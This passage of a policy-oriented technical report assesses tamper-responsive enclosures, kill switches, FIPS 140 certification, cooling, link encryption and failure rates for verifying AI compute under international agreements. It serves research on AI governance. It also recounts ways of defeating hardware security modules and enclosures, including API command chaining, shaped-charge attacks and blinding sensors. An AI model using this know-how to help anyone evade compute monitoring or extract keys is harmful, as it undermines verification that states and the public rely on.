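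The unsolved problems listed in the talk suggest that the approach is not yet suitable for immediate deployment, although the talk describes it that way. Operators would need permits to store and handle the explosives, and trained staff to install and maintain the equipment. The finished units would have to meet shipping regulations, and would need a safe method of disposal and containment that protects people even during deliberate tampering. The next step would be a sealed unit that people could transport and handle without a licence. Until one exists, few data centres are likely to accept explosives in trays that technicians handle.

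Any destructive response is also hard to test, because each test destroys an accelerator. *International Security Applications* proposes extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand, including a test that the self-disablement mechanism triggers. For the 40,000 GPUs at the 100-megawatt site, this would destroy 40. If one mechanism in a hundred were faulty, a sample of 40 would include no faulty ones about two times in three. A sample of 1,000, from a production run of a million accelerators, would almost certainly include at least one.

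### False alarms and sabotage

At the previous section's illustrative rate of about 1,000 false alarms a year, the 100-megawatt site would lose 4,000 of its 40,000 GPUs each year if every alarm permanently disabled the GPUs involved. That rate is far too high for a destructive response, though it is tolerable for a lock.

One solution is to destroy the device only after an unmistakable break-in, and to respond to weaker signs of tampering by locking it and sending an inspector. This works well while the owner is cooperating. But a state that has expelled the inspectors would accept a locked device as long as its engineers could keep each disturbance below the threshold that triggers destruction.

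Requiring two sensors to detect tampering before the device destroys anything would also reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then prevent the destruction by blinding only one of them. The requirement would reduce false alarms less if both sensors reacted to the same harmless cause, such as heat.

Somebody might also trigger the tamper response on purpose. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which proposes hardware with mathematically proven security, accepts that destructive elements discourage physical attacks but warns that they could be used to deny the owner service. A saboteur with access to a data centre can always break things, but a destructive enclosure would let them ruin an expensive accelerator just by drilling a hole in the enclosure.

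### The fear of a kill switch

Owners also worry that a foreign government could use a kill switch to turn their accelerators off. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a survey of the field, defines a kill switch as any manipulation of a chip's software or hardware that would instantly destroy the chip. In AI governance, the term also covers remote shutdown that leaves the chip intact.

Some proposals for AI agreements include ways to disable chips, which gives owners reason to worry. *How to Catch a GPU* finds kill switches in four of the eight proposals it compares. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists remote deactivation among its verification methods, so that the treaty's Executive Council could disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify.

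Petrie and colleagues reply that the self-contained tamper circuits described earlier would leave no way to trigger the destructive response remotely, even for a hacker who took over the guarantee processor through the network. This is a good answer to the fear that someone could destroy a country's accelerators with a command, provided the finished devices match the design.

Confirming that they do would be difficult. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that a state involved in the design might hide a means of sabotage triggered by a particular signal or a timer. A timer needs no outside connection, so isolating the circuit does not rule it out. *International Security Applications* adds that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or chip logic. It suggests that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's accelerators, which would give each bloc a reason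 to make them strong. But if those enclosures could also destroy their contents, each bloc would be running its AI industry on hardware that its rival had built the means to destroy.

Even a circuit with no data connection can be triggered by changes in its surroundings. If an abnormal temperature could cause permanent disablement, a hacker who took control of a data centre's cooling system might destroy thousands of accelerators. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the temperature and supply voltage sensors mentioned in the previous section erase keys but not destroy hardware, although this would weaken protection against attacks that use heat or cold.

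The reply also concerns only the tamper response, and a flexHEG can stop an accelerator in other ways. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest in the overview that guarantee processors could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Another option is an operating licence that an outside authority must renew. These shutdowns are reversible, but a government that loses its AI systems during a crisis may not care much about that. Petrie and colleagues also consider permanent limits on what future updates may do, but conclude that early versions probably could not enforce them, partly because it is hard to define a "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to check.

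The parties can avoid these powers by choosing a different configuration. They could require several rival states to approve each update, or give every device a basic set of permitted uses that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne note that under the second option, nobody could repair a security flaw in the irrevocable part without the user's cooperation. The configuration most reassuring to owners only verifies past use, with no forced updates or licences.

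In that configuration, the enclosure doesn't need to destroy anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper-evident assurance, similar to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a more suitable standard than absolute tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne's development plan also starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, and leaves one that could stop an openly hostile state to a possible separate project. If the enclosure responds only by erasing keys or locking a tray, inspectors can reverse the effects of a false alarm. But the other parties have to accept that a state could leave the agreement with all of its accelerators still working.

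## How mature is the technology in payment and military hardware?

Banks have kept cryptographic keys in tamper-responsive modules for decades, and no physical break of the best ones is publicly known. However, these modules are small, run cool and handle little data, and their owners want the protection to work. Armed forces have built equipment that destroys its own chips, but most of the evidence on how well it works is secret.

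### From lid switches to the IBM 4758

Physical protection for secret keys is much older than computers. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes naval codebooks weighted so that sailors could sink them, Russian code pads printed on a material that burned furiously, and a US wartime cipher machine that came with thermite charges. These all relied on someone acting in time, and enemies often captured keys in surprise attacks. Designers therefore built some cipher machines so that opening the case erased the key settings.

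Banks adopted tamper-resistant hardware in the 1970s to protect customers' PINs, particularly from the banks' own staff. They did not expect commercial operating systems to be secure enough, so they moved the PIN calculations into separate hardware security modules (HSMs). The first HSMs were metal boxes with switches under the lid. Opening the lid cut the power to the key memory and erased the keys. This happened every time a maintenance crew changed the batteries, so bank staff had to reload the keys afterward.

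Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. A dishonest maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core, which sat in a block of hard, opaque epoxy. Even then, a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and touch a probe to a chip.

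High-end modules therefore had a sensor in the epoxy as well. In IBM's µABYSS system of the mid-1980s, loops of fine wire ran through it, and breaking the wire erased the keys. An attacker could still sandblast the epoxy slowly until the wires showed, then bridge them. IBM used a printed membrane instead in its 4753 module, launched in 1991, and improved the membrane in the 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s. An attacker working inwards through a 4758 would meet four layers:

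1. The potting compound is chemically similar to the membrane beneath it. Someone cutting into it has trouble even finding the conductors, let alone connecting to them.
2. The membrane is a sensor mesh, made of a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors.
3. A solid aluminium shield blocks radio signals that could reveal what the processor is doing. It lies inside the membrane so that nobody can cut a slot in it to act as an antenna.
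4. The core contains the processor and the key memory. A filter on the power supply stops signals from leaking out along the power cable.

### What the standards test

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. Licensed laboratories test products against the standard, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes certificates for those that pass. The standard's first version dates from 1994 and the second, FIPS 140-2, from 2001. FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019 and relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major changes to the technical requirements.

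The table summarises the physical requirements of FIPS 140-2, in which each level adds to the one before. It is based on *Surveying the Physical Landscape* (2017), a presentation by the product-testing company UL.

| Level | Physical protection | Attacker assumed in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade construction | Passive, with no tools |
| 2 | Opaque casing or coating that shows tampering, with seals or pick-resistant locks on covers | Has cheap, common tools and little time |
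| 3 | Hard potting or a strong case that is seriously damaged by attempts to remove it; erases keys when someone opens a maintenance cover | Has handled the module before, knows the basics of its design and has moderate time |
| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion and erases keys, plus protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Has advanced knowledge, specialised tools and unlimited time |

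In this scheme, a level 2 module is tamper-evident, and only level 4 requires a fully tamper-responsive enclosure. Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and thinks experts could often attack level 3 devices easily. One reason may be that the standard test of whether a coating is hard, as UL points out, involves no milling, drilling or grinding, which a serious attacker would probably try first.

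Of the 2,727 validations UL counted between 1995 and 2016, only 20 were at level 4 overall. This figure somewhat understates the number of strong enclosures, because some modules with a lower overall level passed parts of the level 4 physical tests.

The payment card industry (PCI) has its own rules for HSMs and for the terminals where customers enter their PINs. A laboratory estimates how hard an attack would be by giving it points for the time, expertise and information it requires. A device passes only if every successful attack on a secret scores at least the threshold for that secret. UL's examples are 26 points for PINs and 35 for keys. With these thresholds, a terminal would fail if a 20-point attack could read its PINs, even if reading its keys took a 40-point attack.

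A points system grades the effort an attack takes, which in one respect makes it closer to what the parties to an AI agreement need. But the thresholds are meant to protect payments. A criminal will give up if an attack costs more than the stolen PINs are worth, whereas a state trying to hide a training run could have reasons to spend far more. Payment HSMs also do not always have level 4 enclosures. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* describes the company's payment and general-purpose products as validated at level 3.

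### What a certificate does not cover

When IBM launched the 4753, it sorted attackers into three classes: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. It designed the 4758 to stop funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists with the best equipment. Level 4 therefore nominally covers states, but Anderson notes that this class now also includes commercial competitors and even university teams. A module could keep out a university team and still fail against a national laboratory, so a level 4 certificate does not show that a module would withstand an attack by a state.

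Level 4 puts no time limit on the attacker, but the laboratory has to stop testing at some point. A pass means that the module met the requirements and that the laboratory did not get in with the methods it used. It does not provide an estimate of how much a break-in would cost or how much cheaper the second one would be. A state could buy dozens of modules to practise on.

The tests also cover only the attacks that the standard defines. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for a recent IBM module, marks the category "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. IBM may well have defended against such attacks, but the certificate does not show that it did. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey by an IBM engineer, describes one unusual attack. A shaped charge, an explosive that produces a narrow jet, can penetrate a package at about 7.6 kilometres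 a second and could disable the erasing circuit before it cuts power to the memory. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to restore the power and save the keys.

Weingart argues that physical security must be re-evaluated periodically because attack methods improve. Certificates expire, but a data centre may keep its accelerators for years, and the walls of 10,000 enclosures would be hard to replace when a new attack appears.

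FIPS 140 is a standard for protecting keys and other secrets, so a module can pass level 4 without protecting a guarantee processor's readings or being able to disable an accelerator.

### Which products hold level 4 now

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines, a small Brooklyn company. These products are probably the four in this table.

| Product | Certificate | Validated | Expired |
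|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCER R1 (Private Machines) | 3932 | May 2021 | 23 May 2026 |
| IBM 4769 | 4079 | November 2021 | 21 September 2026 |
| IBM 4769 with different firmware | 4553 | July 2023 | 21 September 2026 |
| IBM 4770 | 4558 | August 2023 | 21 September 2026 |

The dates for the first three certificates come from entries in a public database: sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. The four certificates cover only three hardware designs, since two are for the same IBM card.

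All four were certified under FIPS 140-2. NIST set those certificates to expire and move to a historical list after five years or on 21 September 2026, whichever came first, so none of the four is current. They lapsed because of the change of standard rather than any discovered weakness, and NIST still supports buying and using historical modules for existing systems.

Replacements are arriving slowly. NIST validated the ENFORCER R2 on 9 November 2026, and its certificate was active in early December. The R2 was already awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It is probably a level 4 product like its predecessor, but NIST's list of active certificates does not show levels. Two versions of the IBM 4770 were still under review on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The ENFORCER therefore appears to be the only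 product line counted by Petrie and Aarne that has a current certificate.

The active list also includes NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which NIST validated on 28 July 2026. The standard covers all kinds of cryptography, including pure software, and a chip can meet level 1 with ordinary construction, so the validation does not mean that NVIDIA has put the H100 in a tamper-responsive enclosure.

### The ENFORCER, a server inside an enclosure

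Most level 4 modules are cards that plug into a server. The ENFORCER has room for a whole server, which makes it the nearest precedent for an accelerator tray. *Private Machines*, a page by the software company HashiCorp about a partner, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first "cloud-ready server" certified at level 4. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers the ENFORCER R1, which appears to be the same hardware, and lists Penumbra Security as the testing laboratory.

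The *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* for the R1 describes one metal box inside another. A tamper-sensitive membrane completely surrounds the inner box. A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor monitors the membrane, the temperature and the voltage, and erases its keys if it detects tampering. Changing the battery in the first HSMs required opening the enclosure, but the R1's battery is outside it. All the connections run through two ribbon cables.

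The inner box can hold one ordinary server motherboard with up to 16 processor cores, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of storage. The compatible boards are about 17 centimetres square, and their processors draw at most about 100 watts. The list of permitted components does not include a GPU.

Private Machines will not return a module to service after someone breaks into it. Users can ask the Security Anchor for its status and the cause of the alarm, but according to the policy, they should not trust a tampered module's answer. An inspector would face the same problem with an accelerator and would need evidence of tampering that does not come from the device.

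The most important limitation is that the certificate applied only while the server in the inner box was switched off. Turning the server on erased most of the keys and permanently invalidated the certificate, and a status light turned blue to show this. Anybody with access to the module could turn the server on, since the command required no password. The laboratory therefore certified a small key store, with about 800 kilobytes of space for customers' keys, in an enclosure big enough for a server.

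HashiCorp's page presents the product as a way to run its Vault software in a level 4 environment, but the certificate would no longer apply if Vault ran on the inner server. The membrane and the Security Anchor might protect a running server just as well, but the certificate doesn't show that they would, or how often a running server would cause false alarms. The R1 shows that a manufacturer can wrap a membrane around a server-sized box and pass the level 4 tests. The R2 would be a much stronger precedent if its certificate covered the server while it was running.

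### Broken enclosures and broken software

Researchers have extracted keys from an IBM 4758, but they did it through the software interface and left the enclosure intact. Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the module but never found a way to attack the hardware, despite having backgrounds in mathematics, physics, software and banking. Anderson and Mike Bond did find flaws in the commands the module accepted from its host computer. A programmer with access to that computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module leak PINs or keys.

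Permitted commands can combine to leak a key. In a simplified example, a module has two keys, A and B. One command exports B encrypted under A, so that another module can import it. A second command decrypts customer data with A. Each command is reasonable alone, but an attacker can export B in encrypted form, submit the result as if it were customer data, and receive B unencrypted. The attacker never touches the enclosure, so even a perfect one would not prevent this.

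The 4758 inherited most of the flaws in its commands from older devices it had to remain compatible with, and most other modules were worse. Further problems appeared whenever Visa required new operations for its payment network. The 4758's operating system was formally verified and did not have the failures that researchers found in some rival products. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto hardware security module that let them install their own firmware and download all of the module's secrets. They found the error by experimenting with an emulator from the manufacturer's development kit, then confirmed it on a real module.

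People have also undermined good hardware by ignoring procedures. Banks split master keys into two or three parts so that no one person held the whole key. Some managers found entering the parts tedious and gave them all to the maintenance engineer. In one case, a dishonest engineer got the managers to type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke.

There have been physical failures too, mostly in simpler devices. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the working chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270, a device protected by wires in epoxy. Cutting the power to an older security module was supposed to erase its master keys, but the module had used the same keys for years, and they had left a permanent imprint on its memory. When the memory was powered up again, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the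 keys.

Payment terminals have a worse security record than HSMs. Anderson describes card terminals that attackers could trivially compromise, which led to counterfeit cards and manipulated transactions. A thief who captures PINs at the terminal doesn't need to attack the bank's HSM. An accelerator enclosure would have a similar weakness if the guarantee processor relied on measurements from equipment outside it.

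Anderson concludes that the best modules withstand all known physical attacks, and that people defeat them only through flaws in their software or in the devices connected to them. This is encouraging for the enclosure, but the evidence is limited because attackers had little reason to spend years on the hardware while the software had flaws. If the guarantee processor's software were sound, a state would have to attack the enclosure itself, and the payment industry's experience includes few public tests of that kind.

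### Military equipment

Military designers have long had to assume that an enemy with a good laboratory will capture their equipment. They have also had to deal with insiders such as the Walker family, whose members sold US Navy keys to the Russians for more than 20 years. After that case, engineers paid more attention to protecting keys in transit. They tried to make stolen key material worthless by ensuring that nobody could extract the key from its container, or that extraction would be obvious.

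Some military devices can destroy their own memory chips. Anderson describes chips potted in steel cans with a thermite charge, precisely sized to destroy the chip without releasing gas from the can. This is the closest public precedent for the destructive responses in the previous section, but the chips are small and the people who carry the equipment want the charge to work.

Military equipment must also tolerate temperatures from −55 to +155 °C. This conflicts with the usual defence against attackers who freeze memory chips, which is to erase the keys when the device gets too cold. Commercial HSMs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived.

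Little else is public. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had been working on physical security for over 25 years and that the results remained classified, so it is impossible to judge from public sources how often military devices fail to destroy themselves when they should, or destroy themselves by accident. Both rates would matter greatly for a data centre with 10,000 trays. It is equally hard to know whether rival states have defeated these devices, because a state that had done so would want to keep exploiting the weakness, and a victim that found out would rarely want to publicise it.

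Because military designs are secret, it is unclear whether armed forces already have an enclosure that could stop a state from breaking in, or have tried and failed to build one. Even a successful secret design might be of limited use, since the other parties to an agreement would want to inspect it before relying on it. The states most likely to sign an AI agreement may also have decades of unpublished experience in breaking into each other's equipment.

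### An HSM compared with an accelerator tray

The table compares an HSM card and the ENFORCER R1 with a compute tray from the Vera Rubin rack. The tray's heat figure is the site's 100 megawatts divided by its 10,000 trays, so it includes a share of the power used by the switches and cooling equipment.

| | HSM card, such as the IBM 4770 | ENFORCER R1 | Vera Rubin compute tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A card in a server slot | A box around a 17-centimetre motherboard | A drawer in a 60-centimetre-wide rack |
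| Heat | Up to 75 watts from a standard slot | About 100 watts from the processor, if switched on | About 10,000 watts |
| Data crossing the wall | Short messages, such as PINs and keys | A serial port, in its certified state | About 14 terabytes a second |
| Number at one site | Usually a few | Usually a few | About 10,000 |
| Repair | Replace the card | Replace the unit after tampering | Technicians remove and service the tray |

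The largest difference is in data rate. Suppose a bank's HSM checks 10,000 PINs a second and each check involves a kilobyte of data. The HSM then handles 10 megabytes a second, less than a millionth of what the four GPUs in a tray can exchange with the rest of the data centre. A few thin wires can carry the HSM's traffic through the enclosure wall, but a tray needs many fast connections as well as power and coolant, and every opening interrupts the mesh.

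Manufacturers have built level 4 modules as specialised products for customers who buy relatively few. A bank with a few modules can tolerate a rate of false alarms that would be unmanageable across 10,000 trays.

The need for repair may be the hardest difference to overcome. A bank can throw away a faulty HSM and load a backup of its keys into a new one. A tray holds four expensive GPUs and often fails because of a minor fault in some other part, so technicians will want to open the enclosure, fix the fault and close it again. Dishonest engineers exploited that kind of access in early HSMs, so manufacturers sealed the core permanently.

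## Can an enclosure fit hardware that runs hot and needs repair?

Engineers could probably use mostly existing technology to cool and connect AI accelerators inside a sealed enclosure. Repair is the harder problem, because accelerators fail often and every repair is a reason to open the seal. The designer's choice of where to put the security boundary affects how serious each problem is.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

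The table compares four boundaries for the Vera Rubin rack and the 100-megawatt site. It assumes each board carries two GPUs, as in NVIDIA's earlier GB200 rack.

| Boundary | GPUs exposed by one breach | Enclosures at the site | Links that cross the wall | Adding it to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 40,000 | All links to other chips | Impossible if built into the chip |
| Board | 2 | 20,000 | Links to other boards, switches and the network | Hard, because it must fit one particular board |
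| Tray | 4 | 10,000 | Links to switches and the network | Easier, because trays have standard dimensions |
| Rack | 72 | 555 | Links to other racks | Easiest |

A boundary around the chip gives an attacker the smallest target. Petrie and Aarne expect that altering the logic inside would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. The manufacturer can also add the protection early in the supply chain, before anyone can tamper with the finished board.

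The main drawback of such changes is how long they would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add them to all the leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

A tray or rack enclosure could be ready sooner because it depends less on the details of the accelerator. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) adds that enclosures could allow an agreement to cover older chips that lack their own verification features. It describes enclosing a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on the same job, as particularly promising. A gateway machine could check the traffic entering and leaving the pod, in which whole training steps are easier to recognise than in the traffic of a single chip.

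But a larger enclosure gives an attacker more GPUs per breach. Someone who wanted 1,000 unmonitored GPUs would have to open 1,000 chip enclosures or 250 trays, but only 14 racks. A larger enclosure also has more places where a flaw could occur.

The size of the enclosure has less effect on the damage from false alarms. If each enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, as assumed earlier, the site would have 4,000 a year with chip enclosures and about 55 with rack enclosures. Because each rack alarm would involve 72 GPUs, the alarms would affect about 4,000 GPUs a year either way. Inspectors would make far fewer visits with rack enclosures, but each mistaken shutdown would interrupt much more work.

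Designers can also put one protective boundary inside another. An enclosure around a tray of protected chips would make it harder for an attacker to position delicate tools.

### Getting the heat out

The hardware security modules in the previous section give off about 75 to 100 watts of heat. A single B200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and the Vera Rubin generation needs more power. The 100-megawatt site uses 2,500 watts for each Rubin GPU, including the GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and cooling equipment. ASUS (2026), which sells liquid cooling for these racks, says traditional air cooling cannot handle such workloads.

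Liquid-cooled machines usually have a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, pressed against each chip. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to get the heat through a secure enclosure.

The first is to run the wall between the chip and the cold plate, which keeps all the plumbing outside. The wall then has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a layer is

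ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat flowing through it, t its thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Suppose a designer put the quarter-millimetre capacitive cover described earlier over a 1,200-watt chip with a face of 16 square centimetres. Flexible circuit film conducts roughly 0.3 watts per metre per degree, so the difference would be

1,200 × 0.00025 / (0.3 × 0.0016) ≈ 625 °C

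The chip would fail long before it got that hot. To keep the temperature difference to 10 °C, a layer of the same thickness would have to conduct heat about 60 times better. A sensor mesh for this position would therefore have to be made of different materials or be only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick.

The second option is to put the cold plate inside the enclosure and run coolant pipes through the wall, which would require large openings. Removing 10,000 watts from a tray with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 14 litres a minute. At two metres a second, that flow needs a pipe with an inner diameter of about 12 millimetres, 40 times the diameter of the holes that the capacitive cover was designed to detect. An attacker could disconnect the hose and push a tool up the pipe. Petrie and Aarne suggest a barrier in the opening that lets liquid through but blocks tools. The attacker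 would also have to cut through the pipe to reach the electronics, so a designer could put sensors on the section of pipe inside the enclosure.

A closed loop avoids these openings. Coolant circulates entirely inside the enclosure and passes its heat to an outer loop through a heat exchanger in the wall. The inner coolant must therefore run warmer than the outer loop, and the pump sits inside the seal, where it is hard to replace. A server from the cooling company Iceotope is a partial precedent. It runs AI hardware in a sealed chassis filled with a non-conducting liquid, and it reports the pump's health, the fluid level and the temperature, so operators can spot some faults without opening it. But the chassis has no tamper sensors, and its network ports carry less than a hundredth of the traffic of a Vera Rubin tray.

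The last option is for air-cooled machines, whose enclosures need openings for airflow. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path through, and using radio waves to check that the foam has not changed shape. Staat and colleagues tested their radio system by pushing needles into a metal box and a server, so the idea still needs testing on changes to foam in an air opening. Some liquid-cooled machines would need air openings too. For example, a GPU server that Supermicro (2026) sells with cold plates still has up to four fans.

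Pipes through the wall look like the simplest choice for a Vera Rubin tray, which already receives its coolant through two hoses. The design would still have to account for the effect of heat on the tamper sensors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training those models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power use at the same moment, for instance when a job stops, which can change a data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts. Thousands of enclosures would then warm or cool together, and sensors that reacted to temperature could give hundreds of false alarms at once.

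### Encrypting the data that crosses the wall

An enclosure protects only what is inside it. If data left the enclosure unencrypted, an attacker could attach a probe to a cable and copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They could also alter the operation counts sent between guarantee processors, or use an extra device to join two clusters that the owner had declared to be separate.

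Encryption can prevent all of this if the guarantee processors control the keys. Each processor would share its key only with approved devices, so other accelerators could not read the data. The processor would also reject any message altered in transit.

Petrie and Aarne propose using AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. The sender uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data. It can prepare this stream in advance, so encryption adds almost no delay. It then calculates a short tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. The sender must never reuse a starting value for the counter with the same key, because an attacker might then work out secret information.

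To estimate the cost, Petrie and Aarne count about 50 operations to encrypt each byte and half as many again to authenticate it, or 75 in total. They compare this with an H100 GPU, which can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. For NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, the share of the H100's computing power is

900 × 10⁹ bytes a second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

The table gives the same calculation for traffic between the GPU and its memory, and for traffic over PCIe, the slower connection to the CPU and the wider network.

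| Traffic | Bytes a second | Encryption operations a second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 billion | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 billion | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

The encryption overhead therefore depends on what the enclosure contains. An enclosure around only the processor would require encrypting memory, NVLink and PCIe traffic, with an overhead of about 15 per cent. Putting the memory inside reduces the overhead to 3.9 per cent. If the enclosure is also large enough to contain all the NVLink connections, only PCIe traffic needs encryption, and the overhead falls to 0.5 per cent.

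These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the extra energy and circuitry that encryption might need. A dedicated encryption circuit could do the work, probably more efficiently, so a GPU would not have to give up that share of its own arithmetic. The share has also fallen, because computing speed has grown faster than bandwidth. For a Rubin GPU, with 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second, the same method gives about 1.5 per cent.

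Much of the hardware is already on sale. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic, though this adds some delay, and modern network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing, NVIDIA's system for protecting data while a chip is using it, on eight-GPU B300 servers and 72-GPU GB300 racks. The Vera Rubin rack encrypts every link among its GPUs and CPUs.

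Existing systems, however, are meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machines. Under an AI agreement, the customer and the operator may be the same state, which could set up encrypted links between accelerators it had promised to keep apart. The guarantee processors would therefore have to take over key exchange. Petrie and Aarne warn that replacing large operators' systems for managing networks and encryption would be costly.

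Network switches cause another difficulty, because some of them speed up training by adding together the numbers that pass through them, which they can't do with encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would need the same protection as the accelerators, so that they could safely decrypt the data, process it and encrypt it again. If all the switches in the Vera Rubin racks processed data this way, protecting the nine switch trays in each rack would require about 5,000 more enclosures at the 100-megawatt site. An enclosure around the whole rack would already contain the switches.

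### How often accelerators fail

Meta's Llama 3 run provides a useful estimate of how often somebody might need to open an enclosure. Over 54 days, training on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of these interruptions, or 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs ran for

16,384 × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years

which gives about 0.13 hardware interruptions per GPU per year, or about ten a year for a rack of 72.

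This is best read as a rough upper bound on openings, because an operator can often clear a fault remotely by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. The 78 per cent also includes suspected faults and unplanned maintenance, and one bad part can interrupt a run several times. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times, but there may have been more repairs than that, because software may have removed a faulty server from the job automatically and left it for a technician to open later. Openings could also exceed the bound, since it leaves out faults that never stopped the run, such as the failure of a redundant fan.

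Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware again caused 78 per cent of them. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.08 hardware interruptions per GPU per year, or six a year for 72 GPUs. Interruptions can far outnumber broken machines, since they traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. However, they also report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which implies nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU from all causes as in the 32,000-GPU job.

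Newer hardware does not necessarily fail less. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in South Korea that had 17 failures in 55 days. That is about 0.22 per GPU per year, although the sample is small and the count includes some machines that had only slowed down. The recommended response to every GPU error code in the study was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

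Machines fail much more often when they are new. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day during the first deployment of a cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators, and restoring a faulty server could take a day or more.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | Per GPU or accelerator per year | Per 72 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | Interruptions blamed on hardware | 0.13 | 10 |
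| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions blamed on hardware | 0.08 | 6 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | All recorded failures | 0.22 | 16 |
| *SIGMA*, about 1,600 new accelerators | All disruptions | 1.3 | 90 |

None of these figures is a direct count of repairs. The closest evidence is second-hand, from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those rates are per eight-GPU server, 72 GPUs would have two to five hardware failures a year.

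### Moving the fragile parts outside

A designer could put an accelerator's drives, power supplies and fans outside the enclosure, as makers of hardware security modules did with batteries, but judging by the Llama 3 figures, this would probably help only a little. Drives and power supplies caused six of the 419 interruptions, while the GPUs and their memory caused roughly 60 per cent. Drives caused more trouble in the newer Meta data, partly because of a firmware bug. A faulty network card could be easy to replace if it were outside the enclosure, but Petrie and Aarne consider that card a promising place for the guarantee processor. If the processor were there, the card would have to be inside.

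### Sealing in spare accelerators

Another option is to leave the enclosure closed when something breaks. Petrie and Aarne suggest including more accelerators than the owner needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. The enclosure would stay useful until the spares ran out.

Suppose that one in ten of the hardware interruptions in the Llama 3 run left a GPU permanently dead. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would lose about five in five years. If the owner relied on only 64 and treated the other eight as spares, about 19 racks in 20 would still have at least 64 working GPUs after five years. At three times that failure rate, the average rack would lose 13, so eight spares would usually be too few. The number of spares needed therefore depends heavily on the real proportion of permanent failures, which the interruption figures do not include.

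The calculation also assumes that GPUs fail one at a time, but a coolant leak or a broken power connection could disable a whole tray or even a rack. Spares work better in NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid and one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

A dead accelerator is also a problem for inspectors, because it looks much like one that the state has silenced to hide its work. Harack and colleagues suggest that other hardware in the pod might be able to prove that the dead chip is switched off. The state could then account for the chip without anyone opening the enclosure.

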